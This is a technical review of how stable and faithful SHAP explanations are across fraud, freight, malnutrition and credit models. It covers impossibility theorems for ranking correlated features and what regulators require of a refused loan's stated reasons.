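A marginal SHAP value depends only on the function the model computes and on the background rows. If a tree ensemble and a neural network gave every possible payment the same score, their SHAP values would also be identical. In practice, two models trained on the same data agree on many payments but not all, and they can differ greatly on the artificial records SHAP assembles from pieces of real ones. Some of the disagreement between their explanations therefore reflects real differences between the models. The rest comes from the explainer, the background rows or the test, and analysts can easily mistake it for a property of the model family.

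The two versions of Uddin's fraud study rank the models in almost opposite order. Both use the IEEE-CIS data, which contain 590,540 remote card payments from about six months, 3.5% of them fraudulent.

### The April version

In the April 2026 version of *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, Uddin and Aziz compared XGBoost, an LSTM, a GraphSAGE network and a Transformer, which is an attention-based neural network. They drew 30 samples of 200 test payments, ranked the features by global importance in each sample, and computed Kendall's W across the 30 rankings. They treated a W above 0.7 as high stability, suitable for regulatory documentation, a W between 0.5 and 0.7 as moderate stability, and anything lower as a reason for caution.

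| Model | Explainer | Features ranked | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 431 columns | 0.9912 |
| LSTM | DeepExplainer | 431 columns | 0.4962 |
| Transformer | GradientExplainer | 431 columns | 0.5092 |
| Graph network | Kernel SHAP | 64 hidden numbers | 1.0000 |

Uddin and Aziz concluded that the XGBoost and graph explanations were suitable for documentation under SR 11-7, a US supervisory guidance on model risk, and advised caution with the other two. (The Transformer's score falls in their moderate band, but their table labels it low.)

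Only the sample of cases varied, so the scores measure how much a global ranking depends on which 200 payments the analyst picks. That is a minor concern for a bank that can explain thousands.

The cut-offs also don't adjust for the number of rankings. With the same average agreement between pairs of samples, the LSTM's W would have been 0.65 over three samples, in the moderate band, and 0.74 over two, high enough for regulatory documentation.

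Each model also had its own explainer, so a low W could come from differences between the models or between the explainers. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models* compares explainers on classifiers that predict the activity of chemical compounds. In three of four cases, Kernel SHAP and a method specific to the model type gave different importance distributions for the same trained model. The exception was the random forest, explained with Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP. In the fraud study, DeepExplainer and Kernel SHAP also disagreed about the LSTM.

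Uddin and Aziz acknowledged below their table that the graph network's perfect score applies only to its hidden numbers, but they still labelled the result suitable for documentation.

Their faithfulness scores do not support the contrast between XGBoost and the LSTM either. The first two rows show the AUC with only the model's top features, and the last two show the drop in AUC without them.

| | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 15 |
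|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, AUC retained | 0.5000 | 0.5011 | 0.5108 |
| LSTM, AUC retained | 0.4949 | −0.0014 | 0.6498 |
| XGBoost, fall in AUC | 0.1933 | 0.2595 | 0.2877 |
| LSTM, fall in AUC | 0.5532 | 0.0672 | 0.1333 |

Uddin and Aziz criticized the LSTM for its near-chance result at five features, but XGBoost's result was exactly at chance. With fifteen features, XGBoost's AUC had barely changed, while the LSTM's had reached 0.65. A model that gives every payment the same score has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A tree ensemble could do this when most of its splits use columns that the procedure has blanked out.

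The LSTM's figures are also hard to believe, even apart from the impossible negative value. Removing the top five features lowered the AUC by 0.55, from about 0.84 to about 0.29, which is far worse than guessing. Removing the top ten, which include the same five, lowered it by only 0.07. Such erratic numbers are more likely to come from an error in the calculation than from a weakness of recurrent networks.

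### The December revision

Uddin's revision of *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, dated 3 December 2026, changed almost every part of the design. The models now train on the first 60% of the period, and the test covers the last 20%. All four models use the same 445 columns, the original 431 plus 14 that summarise earlier payments. The LSTM also receives the card's previous eight payments, and the Transformer receives the previous sixteen. Uddin trained every model with three seeds and explained the same 2,000 test payments for each, half of them frauds, on the logit scale. The explanations come from path-dependent TreeSHAP for XGBoost and Expected Gradients for the neural networks.

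| | XGBoost | LSTM | Transformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W across three retrained models | 0.907 | 0.951 | 0.858 | 0.826 |
| W across samples of 500 cases | 0.936 | 0.986 | 0.947 | 0.953 |
| Correlation between two explainer runs | – | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Top-10 overlap after 1% noise | 0.654 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Comprehensiveness, frauds, top 10 | 0.561 | 0.383 | 0.402 | 0.362 |
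| Sufficiency, frauds, top 10 (lower is better) | 0.487 | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.586 |
| Average precision | 0.503 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.376 |

The retraining scores correspond to average between-seed Spearman correlations of 0.93 for the LSTM, 0.86 for XGBoost, 0.79 for the Transformer and 0.74 for the graph network. In the April version, the LSTM's explanations had the lowest stability rating and the graph network's had the highest.

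XGBoost had the most faithful explanations of frauds. Replacing its top ten columns removed 56% of the distance between baseline and score, compared with 36% to 40% for the neural networks, and its 95% interval (0.537 to 0.588) does not overlap theirs. XGBoost may lead partly because it relies on fewer columns. For legitimate payments, its sufficiency was no better than the LSTM's (0.520 versus 0.515). Even for frauds, ten columns account for only about half of an XGBoost alert.

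XGBoost was also the least robust to noise. An overlap of 0.654 means that about two of its ten leading columns changed. A tree's output jumps when a value crosses a threshold, and adding noise to 139 columns probably pushes some values across one. Missing data may have made this worse. Uddin filled gaps with the column's median, so a tree can isolate missing values with one threshold just below the median and another just above it. Noise moves a filled value off the median, and the tree may then treat it as an ordinary reading. Real payments do not change in that way, so the test may overstate how fragile XGBoost's explanations are in use.

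The LSTM gave the most consistent explanations but was the weakest model at finding fraud, so a bank would not choose it for that consistency.

### Why the ranking reversed

| | April | December |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Random split | Earlier payments, then later ones |
| LSTM input | One payment | The payment and eight earlier ones |
| Graph links | Both directions in time | Forward only |
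| LSTM explainer | DeepExplainer | Expected Gradients |
| Graph explainer | Kernel SHAP on 64 hidden numbers | Expected Gradients on 445 columns |
| Cases per sample for W | 200 | 500, from a set that is half frauds |
| Columns in W | Apparently all | The leading 30 |
| What varied | Sample of cases | Cases, seeds, explainer runs and noise, separately |

The switch from resampled cases to retrained models cannot fully explain why the LSTM and XGBoost reversed order. The revision also repeats the old kind of test with new samples of cases, and their order reverses there too. The LSTM's W rose from 0.496 to 0.986, while XGBoost's fell from 0.991 to 0.936.

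The new explainer is a more likely reason for the LSTM's higher score, because DeepExplainer has trouble with recurrent layers. But the Transformer's score rose almost as much, from 0.509 to 0.947, and its explainer hardly changed. In April, Uddin and Aziz used GradientExplainer, which implements Expected Gradients, and Uddin programmed the same algorithm directly for the revision.

Larger and more balanced samples probably helped both networks. A random sample of 200 payments contains about seven frauds, so a few unusual ones can change the ranking. The limit of 30 columns fits the pattern best, because dropping the bottom of the list would raise the networks' scores and lower XGBoost's. Hundreds of small, near-equal SHAP values in shifting order pull a neural network's W down, while tied zeros for unused columns can push a tree ensemble's W up. Nobody has tested this explanation, though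 recalculating the April rankings would be enough to do so.

The models themselves also changed. Uddin rebuilt the April design and then replaced its parts in stages, recording the average precision:

| Stage | XGBoost | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| April design | 0.854 | 0.654 |
| Split by time | 0.510 | 0.312 |
| New features and preprocessing | 0.504 | 0.199 |
| Forward-only graph | 0.504 | 0.374 |

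The April version had presented the graph network as its strongest model, but XGBoost did far better on the same test payments. Half of the links in the April graph ran backwards in time, so the network could use later payments to score an earlier one. Uddin suggests that the random split also made the task easier, because payments made close together on one card, along with their fraud labels, ended up in both the training and test sets. This remains a hypothesis, and the test payments also differ between the first two stages. If the hypothesis is right, the April SHAP values describe models that partly relied on information a bank would not have when it scores a payment.

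The study tracked only accuracy during the rebuilding. Because it did not run the explanation tests at each stage, it cannot show how each change affected the ranking of the explanations.

The new ranking is based on three seeds, which give three pairs of models per family. For single payments, the SHAP values of the first LSTM model correlated at 0.965 and 0.972 with those of the other two, compared with 0.929 and 0.932 for XGBoost. This is some support for the LSTM's lead, but both correlations in each family involve the first model, so an unusual first XGBoost run could have lowered both XGBoost correlations. All three seeds also used the same training rows. A bank that retrains usually has new data, and the revision did not measure how much the explanations change in that case.

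The explainers also still differ, and path-dependent TreeSHAP values can shift between seeds even where XGBoost's predictions do not. Running interventional TreeSHAP with the same background rows as for the networks would make the comparison fairer and might narrow the gap.

### Weighting models by the agreement of their explanations

The fraud study began as a test of an ensemble called SGAE (SHAP-Guided Adaptive Ensemble). It combines the fraud probabilities of the LSTM and XGBoost, and uses SHAP to choose the weights for each payment. For a payment, let $A$ be the Spearman correlation between the two models' SHAP values over the $K$ features that matter most globally. The score is

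$$p = w\,p_{\text{LSTM}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{XGB}}, \qquad w = \begin{cases} w_0 + c\tanh(A/\sigma) & \text{if } A \ge 0\\ w_{\text{neg}} & \text{if } A < 0\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $A$.

| | April | December |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | 10 | 5 |
| $w_0$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $w_{\text{neg}}$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| LSTM's weight when $A = 0.6$ | 0.69 | 0.10 |

In April, Uddin and Aziz reported an AUC of 0.8837 for SGAE, against 0.8766 for a fixed ensemble that always gave the LSTM a weight of 0.6. Both had an average precision of 0.4880, and the fixed ensemble had the better F1 score, which balances missed frauds against false alarms. The paper attributed these results to the LSTM's unreliable SHAP values. A simpler explanation is that the two ensembles often gave the LSTM the same weight. The average $A$ was slightly negative, between −0.04 and −0.14 in five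 rounds of cross-validation. Probably more than half of the payments therefore had a negative $A$ and got the weight $w_{\text{neg}} = 0.6$, as in the fixed ensemble.

The revision withdraws all the earlier SGAE results. The old code used test payments to calibrate $\sigma$, choose the top features and provide SHAP's background data, and it scored SGAE on only 500 payments. Uddin could not trace the reported full-test figures to any saved output.

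For the retest, Uddin fixed every setting on the validation data before scoring the test payments. SGAE reached an average precision of 0.5045, against 0.5025 for XGBoost alone. The difference of 0.0020 has a 95% interval from −0.0027 to 0.0074. A fixed weight of 0.15 for the LSTM did about as well, at 0.5027. In three further tests on earlier periods, SGAE was slightly ahead of XGBoost each time, but every interval included zero, and SGAE never beat the fixed weight. The April rule scored only 0.4445 when Uddin applied it to the new models, because it gave the much weaker LSTM at least half the weight.

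Uddin also tested the April explanation for the missing gain, that unreliable SHAP values prevented it. If so, SGAE should gain more over a fixed weight on payments where the LSTM's SHAP values are more repeatable. The gain was 0.0011 in the most repeatable third of payments and 0.0019 in the least repeatable third, so repeatability did not help.

SGAE gives the LSTM more weight as agreement rises, which may be the wrong direction. Among the 2,880 test payments on which the two models made different decisions, higher agreement was associated with XGBoost being right. Uddin ran this analysis after seeing the other results and treats it as exploratory, but it suggests that agreement identifies payments that are easy for both models and is little evidence in favour of the weaker one. Computing the SHAP values also raised scoring time from 3.8 to 10.1 milliseconds per payment.

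An ensemble gains most when its members make different mistakes. McNemar's test cannot show whether the LSTM and XGBoost do, because it compares the number of payments that only the LSTM classifies correctly with the number that only XGBoost does, and the two numbers can be almost equal even when both are large. The test's p-value of 0.984 therefore does not support Uddin and Aziz's conclusion in April that the two models make nearly the same mistakes.

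### Freight and malnutrition data

Balfaqih and Arief used the same explainer for every model in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (November 2026). Their data cover 5,964 shipments of health supplies, and the models predict whether a shipment went by air or by truck and ship. Of the 47 features, 38 are yes/no columns for the destination country. Balfaqih and Arief compared logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and a boosted-tree model, each over twenty seeds, which gives 190 pairs of rankings per model.

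The top-five feature lists from two seeds had an average overlap of 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.38 for the baseline neural network. Two lists of five have an overlap of 0.43 when they share three features and 0.67 when they share four.

The order of the models reverses when all 47 features are compared. Logistic regression had the highest Spearman correlation between seeds, at 0.917, and the tree models had 0.76 to 0.79. Balfaqih and Arief attribute this to the many features near zero, whose order is mostly noise. The top-five score is more relevant for a report that names a few reasons.

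The average top-five overlap between models was 0.44, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1.00. The correlations over all features were higher, between 0.83 and 0.98, because most columns had little influence in any of the models. In logistic regression and the two small networks, much of the attribution went to destinations such as Nigeria and Zambia, while in the tree models and the largest network it went mostly to quantity, price, weight and value. The difference therefore did not depend simply on whether a model was a tree or a neural network. The models that relied on the shipment's own attributes were also more accurate.

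These disagreements are unlikely to come from incorrect explanations. Replacing a model's top five features with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for random features. When the replacement values came from other shipments, the average changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points.

Each seed also drew a new training set and a new sample of cases, so the test is harsher than retraining on fixed data, as the fraud study did. The background was 25 K-Means points, which can give steady but shifted SHAP values for tree models. Balfaqih and Arief checked their Kernel SHAP code against the exact formula for logistic regression on the logit scale, and the two matched almost perfectly. The match confirms the code, but not that 400 coalitions were enough for the tree models. In a purely additive model, Kernel SHAP's regression fits exactly with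 any sample of coalitions large enough to determine the fit. Trees have interactions, so the check cannot show how large their sampling error was.

A smaller study found the opposite of the fraud study's result on noise. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) explained models that predict four levels of malnutrition from 253 records in Madagascar. It added small noise to the inputs and scored how similar the explanations stayed, with 1 as the maximum. Explanations of XGBoost scored 0.978, those of the random forest 0.902 and those of the neural network 0.694.

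The neural network was explained with Kernel SHAP and the tree models with TreeSHAP, so only the neural network's score includes Kernel SHAP's sampling noise. XGBoost's score is suspect because some of its explanations were zero for every feature. To avoid dividing by zero, Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each value, which gives every feature an equal share in an all-zero explanation. If the explanation is still all-zero after noise is added, it gets a perfect score.

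The faithfulness score that Ralinirina and colleagues use also needs care, because it is high when masking the top features changes the prediction little. It is 1 minus the relative change in the prediction, and they read high values as good. XGBoost scored 0.620 whether they masked 3 features or 82, and they call its explanations uninformative. By their formula, masking three features changed the prediction by 38% on average, and masking 79 more added nothing to that change. Those three features seem to have carried the whole effect, in which case the explanation had found the right ones.

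### How far accurate models agree

The April fraud study found no agreement between the global rankings of the LSTM, the Transformer and XGBoost, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.20, none of them significant. But Uddin and Aziz included only columns that at least one model had ranked in its top 30. This lowers the correlations, since a column chosen for its high rank in one model will usually rank lower in the others. Three models that ranked 431 columns at random would have correlations of about −0.3 on such a list, so the reported values are higher than chance would produce. (Their caption gives the number of columns as 405, but three lists of 30 can hold 90 at most, and the p-values fit about 65.) The revision reports correlations between models of 0.50 to 0.96.

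The largest comparison covers 24 public datasets. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on each, and compared the SHAP values of pairs of models on cases where all five gave the same answer. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. In 77% of the comparisons, the models' top three features were not the same. A further experiment added neural networks:

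| Models compared | Average Spearman | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

On the COMPAS data, the top feature in the explanation for labelling a defendant high-risk was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression. On census data about income, sex was among the top three features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. An audit for discrimination could therefore flag one model and pass the other, although both made the same predictions.

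"The same answer" here means the same yes-or-no prediction. One model may put the risk at 51% and the other at 99%, and SHAP explains these scores, so different explanations are to be expected. Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the model family, but the explainer changed too. The tree models were explained with TreeSHAP, and logistic regression with Kernel SHAP using 1,000 sampled coalitions. Linear models have an exact formula that would have avoided the sampling. One of the datasets with the most disagreement has 856 columns, and 1,000 coalitions are barely enough to determine the regression that Kernel SHAP fits to that many. Some of the reported decline in agreement as the number of columns grows may therefore be sampling noise.

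Thackshanaramana regards another experiment as the central result. On fixed training data, the explanations of two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while those of XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. By default, XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, so the seed has no effect and the two models are identical. The fraud study's XGBoost sampled rows and columns at random, and its explanations did change with the seed. The neural network results also support the claim less clearly, since two neural networks agreed only slightly more with each other (0.552) than with a tree model (0.509).

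Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations between several models' explanations of a case, and reporting an explanation with confidence only if the average exceeds 0.7. For cases above 0.7, the explanation had an 89% chance of agreeing with a further model's, compared with 34% for cases below 0.5. This method is useful for choosing a model or learning about the data but, like a DASH average, it cannot determine what a refusal letter should say.

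Different models can also give similar explanations. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning* predicts whether thyroid nodules are malignant. The same six predictors rank highest in its logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models, and only the fourth and fifth swap places. The logistic regression predicted about as well as the other two, which suggests that the models had learned similar functions. In credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports high agreement between the SHAP rankings of an ensemble's component models. SHAP and LIME agreed less, sharing eight of their top ten features but ordering them differently. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

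At the other extreme, *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) compares twelve model families on 199 peptides, which are fragments of mutated tumour proteins that may provoke an immune response. The linear and network models rely mostly on which gene the peptide comes from. The tree models rely on the patient's HLA type, the variant of the molecules that display peptides to immune cells, and some also rely on the peptide's length. A single decision tree assigns no importance to the gene. The paper argues that the two groups cannot both be right about the same data, but each explanation can still be accurate for its own model. If gene and HLA type carry overlapping information in so small a sample, a model could use either one and predict about equally well.

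## What no ranking of correlated features can do

A bank might have several equally accurate models that rely on different correlated features, and want a single feature ranking that holds for all of them and for next year's model. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that any such ranking must leave some features unordered.

### The theorem

They ask for three properties:

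- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more global importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one of any two features above the other.

These definitions are narrower than the usual ones. "Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the model's own importance scores, whether or not those scores reflect what the model responds to, and "stable" means that the ranking does not change at all.

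The theorem assumes that some pair of correlated features has opposite importance rankings in two models. Suppose customers' last two monthly bills nearly always match. Let $b_1$ be last month's bill and $b_2$ the one before, each measured as a difference from the average. One model computes $3b_1 + b_2$ and another computes $b_1 + 3b_2$, so their scores are identical when the bills match. For customers whose bills are one unit above or below average, the global importances of $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 3 and 1 in the first model and 1 and 3 in the second.

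A complete ranking has to put one bill first, say last month's. If the ranking is stable, last month's bill also comes first for the second model, which gives the earlier bill three times as much importance, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Putting the earlier bill first makes the ranking unfaithful to the first model instead. The argument doesn't depend on the Shapley formula, so it applies to any importance score.

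This is the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues call deliberately simple. They concede in an appendix that a fixed ranking obviously cannot agree with models that disagree with each other. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often models disagree.

Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Across 50 XGBoost models of breast-cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in the ranking 48% of the time, while a pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so 2% of the time because one feature clearly mattered more. In loan data from the US lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

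In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one pair of correlated features that more than 10% of 20 models ranked in the less common order. Caraker and colleagues call this a lower bound, because 20 models can easily miss a pair whose true rate is near 10%. But false positives are also likely. By their figures, a pair with a true rate of 5% exceeds 10% by chance 7.5% of the time. A dataset with thirty such pairs would count as unstable about 90% of the time if the pairs were independent.

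In a simulated lending test, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants had a leading reason for refusal that depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. *The Attribution Impossibility* calls such reasons a coin flip, but each could be accurate for the model that made the decision. A refusal letter is misleading if it presents the leading reason as a fact about the applicant that any good model would have found.

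### What the theory predicts for each type of model

The paper also derives how unevenly a model divides importance between two equally useful features with correlation $\rho$.

| Model | Importance of the leading feature divided by the other's | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | Later trees fit what the first choice left over |
| Lasso | Infinite | The penalty keeps one feature and drops the other |
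| Neural network | No general formula | The random starting weights favour one feature |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as trees are added | Trees choose independently |

Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The paper claims an infinite ratio for lasso at any positive correlation, which is too strong, since a lasso with a mild penalty keeps both of two weakly correlated features. The ratio of 1 for random forests makes near-ties easier to see, but chance can still reverse the ranking of two nearly equal values.

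The boosting formula overstates the effect in real trees. At a correlation of 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. A corrected formula, $1/(1-0.6\rho^2)$, fits the single-split trees fairly well.

Caraker and colleagues checked their work in Lean, a proof assistant in which a computer verifies every step. The project contains 305 theorems and 16 axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The central theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes only that two models disagree. The boosting formula depends on several, including one that fixes how often each feature appears in the trees and one that makes importance proportional to that count. Lean can verify what follows from these axioms, but not that real boosted trees obey them. On the breast-cancer data, importance per split varied between features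 by about 35% of its average for single-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6. The random-forest result has only an informal argument. The checking also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms.

The theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when the two features have equal effects and play the same causal role. It is unclear how far apart the effects must be before the order becomes stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and effects 0.2 apart, one of the paper's experiments had a 48% reversal rate and another had no reversals. These experiments did not use true conditional SHAP, as the paper acknowledges.

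### Ties and groups

A ranking can be both faithful and stable if it does not have to order every pair. One way to get such a ranking is to average the importances over many retrained models, as DASH does. The two bills each average 2, so they tie. Another way is to report the bills as a single feature, which has an importance of 4 in both models.

As with any DASH average, the tie does not describe the model in use, which gives one bill three times the weight of the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* treats the lost ordering as information that was unreliable anyway, but that is true only of statements about future models. A bank can report the group as the reason and keep the deployed model's separate values on file, labelled as specific to that model.

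Groups also need a rule for membership. The paper suggests joining features with a correlation above 0.5, but if A correlates with B at 0.6 and B with C at 0.6, A and C may be unrelated. Adding up the importances in a group can also overstate its effect. If a model computes $3b_1 - 2b_2$ and the two bills are equal, their importances add up to 5, although the bills together move the score by only 1 per unit. Adding the signed SHAP values for each case before taking absolute values avoids this problem.

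*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another argument for attributing to groups of features. It proves that one attribution per feature cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group attributions.

A third option is to leave two features unordered when the confidence intervals of their SHAP values overlap. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, this cut reversals from 18.7% to 3.1%, about the same as DASH (3.7%), but it ordered only about half the pairs.

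### When a SHAP value cannot answer the question

The problem with the two bills involves several models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) instead ask whether a single SHAP value from one model shows how that model's output would respond to a change in the feature.

Two models use only credit utilisation, which is 20% for the background customer and 60% for the applicant. In model A, the logit rises steadily from −2 at 20% to 2 at 60%. In model B, it rises from −2 at 20% to 4 at 40%, then falls steadily to 2 at 60%. Utilisation has a SHAP value of 4 in both models. If the applicant cuts utilisation to 50%, the logit falls to 1 in model A and rises to 3 in model B. Someone who knows only the SHAP value cannot tell whether the cut will lower or raise the logit.

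Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds for every method whose attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline and which treats each feature separately when the model has no interactions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. (The first property is often called completeness, which is different from ordering every pair.) The theorem requires some background data outside the range of changes in question, and a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. For any rule that turns SHAP values into a yes-or-no answer, the worst-case success rate on models where the answer is yes and the worst-case success rate on models where it is no add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

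*The Attribution Impossibility* summarises this result as proof that the two properties cannot coexist. That is wrong, since SHAP has both.

The theorem describes a worst case, which may not reflect how typical models behave. Linear models are an exception to it, and a bank that forces its score to rise with utilisation rules out model B. Bilodeau and colleagues address this concern partly with experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and used SHAP values to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. These predictions were close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, the model's plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better.

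The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem, because they treat a SHAP value above a threshold as a prediction that raising the feature raises the output. This rule fails even for a linear model. If the output is $2x$, the average of $x$ is 0 and the applicant has $x=-1$, the SHAP value is −2, although raising $x$ raises the output. The poor scores may therefore be due to the rule as much as to the explanations. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers every possible rule.

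The better defence of SHAP is that it was never meant to answer this question. It divides the difference between the baseline and the prediction among the features, and 4 is the correct value for both models. That justifies the calculation, but people still use SHAP to answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

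Their own remedy is to change the feature and run the model. If the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit, then $n$ random test values within a distance $\delta$ detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an analyst can detect the change 92% of the time with five model runs. Varying ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs. A tree ensemble has no such $L$ because its output jumps at thresholds, but the analyst can read the thresholds from the model and test a value on each side of each one.

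### Irrelevant features with high SHAP values

Huang and Marques-Silva object to SHAP's definition itself. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a logical test, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They argue that if exact SHAP values gave zero to a relevant feature and more to an irrelevant one, the values would mislead people about which features matter.

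Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show this with a small regression tree:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both features equal 1 in the case to explain. The first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, so it is relevant and the second is not. With all four rows as background, the coalition values are 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only the first known, 1.25 with only the second known and 1 with both known. The first feature adds 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0. The second adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

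*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) stresses that no approximation is involved, which separates this criticism from complaints about SHAP software. Unlike the regression tree, some of the critics' other examples average class labels such as 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were quantities, which makes them less convincing.

The critics have also extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that an irrelevant feature can even have the largest SHAP value, and extends the failures to regression models whose output changes smoothly. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are in trained models, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to further research.

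SHAP's defenders can again say that it has a different purpose, which is to explain why the output is 1 instead of the average 0.75. Learning the second feature's value does change the expected output when the first is unknown. The SHAP values also depend on the background. With only the row (0, 1) as background, they are −0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, in line with the critics' definition. With only (0, 0), they are 0.5 and 1, so the second feature again gets the larger value. Still, the example shows that a SHAP value of zero does not mean that a feature makes no difference, because changing the first feature would raise the output from 1 to 1.5.

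Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the problem entirely to how SHAP defines coalition values, not to the Shapley formula, and propose other definitions that avoid the known cases. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the coalition value depends on whether the chosen features are enough to guarantee the prediction. If the value is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others, the first feature in the regression tree gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets zero, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

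This repair has its own drawbacks. The new values do not add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and they are never negative, even for features that lowered the score. The guarantee must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that no real record could have. For numerical outputs, the analyst also has to choose how large a change counts as different. If any change counts, $a$ and $b$ get the same value in the model $100a + b$, because both must be fixed to fix the output. The definition suits a decision such as approve or decline better than a fraud score.

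### What more computation can fix

Sampling more coalitions and background rows brings Kernel SHAP closer to the exact values for the chosen background. It does not change the results in the examples above, because every SHAP value there is already exact.

Training more models can settle some orders. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between two features' importances across retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap. *The Attribution Impossibility* estimates that keeping the chance of a reversed order to 5% takes an average over

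$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. A gap half as large as its standard deviation needs 11 models. For the breast-cancer pair with a correlation of 0.98, the ratio is about 0.15 and the formula gives roughly 120.

The paper nevertheless reports that this pair reversed 30% of the time with averages over 25 models and never with averages over 50. The second result is probably an artefact, because the experiment had only 50 models, so every average over 50 used the same ones. If two features have exactly equal average importance, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models will put them in order.

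## What auditors and regulators ask of an explanation

US bank supervisors, US credit law and the European Union's AI Act all affect how a company explains a model's decisions, but none of them names SHAP, sets a minimum score for stability or faithfulness, or tells a lender how to choose among several valid SHAP explanations. The closest guidance is a paper for insurance supervisors that lists Shapley values as one possible tool. The rules do specify who receives an explanation and what it must describe, which determines whether a wrong reason or one that changes does more harm.

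### One refused loan

Suppose the bank with the invented credit model approves anyone with a logit of −2 or lower, a default probability of at most 12%. The applicant with heavy credit use, one missed payment and a short history has a logit of 1, so the bank rejects the application.

An unfaithful explanation gives this applicant a wrong reason. Suppose the bank also records how long people have lived at their address. The model does not use this column, but in the bank's data the people with short credit histories are exactly those who moved recently. With conditional filling, time at the address therefore provides the same information as the length of the credit history. The two columns get equal SHAP values, and a letter with four reasons lists both. The applicant might then put off a move that would not affect the model's decision.

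An unstable explanation gives different reasons for the same decision. Suppose the software uses marginal filling instead and draws 20 background rows at random from customers, half of whom resemble person A and half person B. The score is 1 every time, but about one time in five the leading reason will differ between two runs, with utilisation first in one and history first in the other. The model uses both features, so both letters name a relevant one, but an applicant who asks for a second copy may get a different leading reason.

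| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Failure that matters more |
|---|---|---|
| US bank supervisors' guidance: independent experts check a bank's models | New version since April 2026, not enforceable | Unfaithful when judging a model, unstable when monitoring it |
| Regulation B: a US lender gives a refused applicant the main reasons | In force | Unfaithful |
| AI Act, Article 13: a provider informs the companies that use its system | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Unstable |
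| AI Act, Article 86: a company explains a decision to the person affected | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 | Unfaithful |
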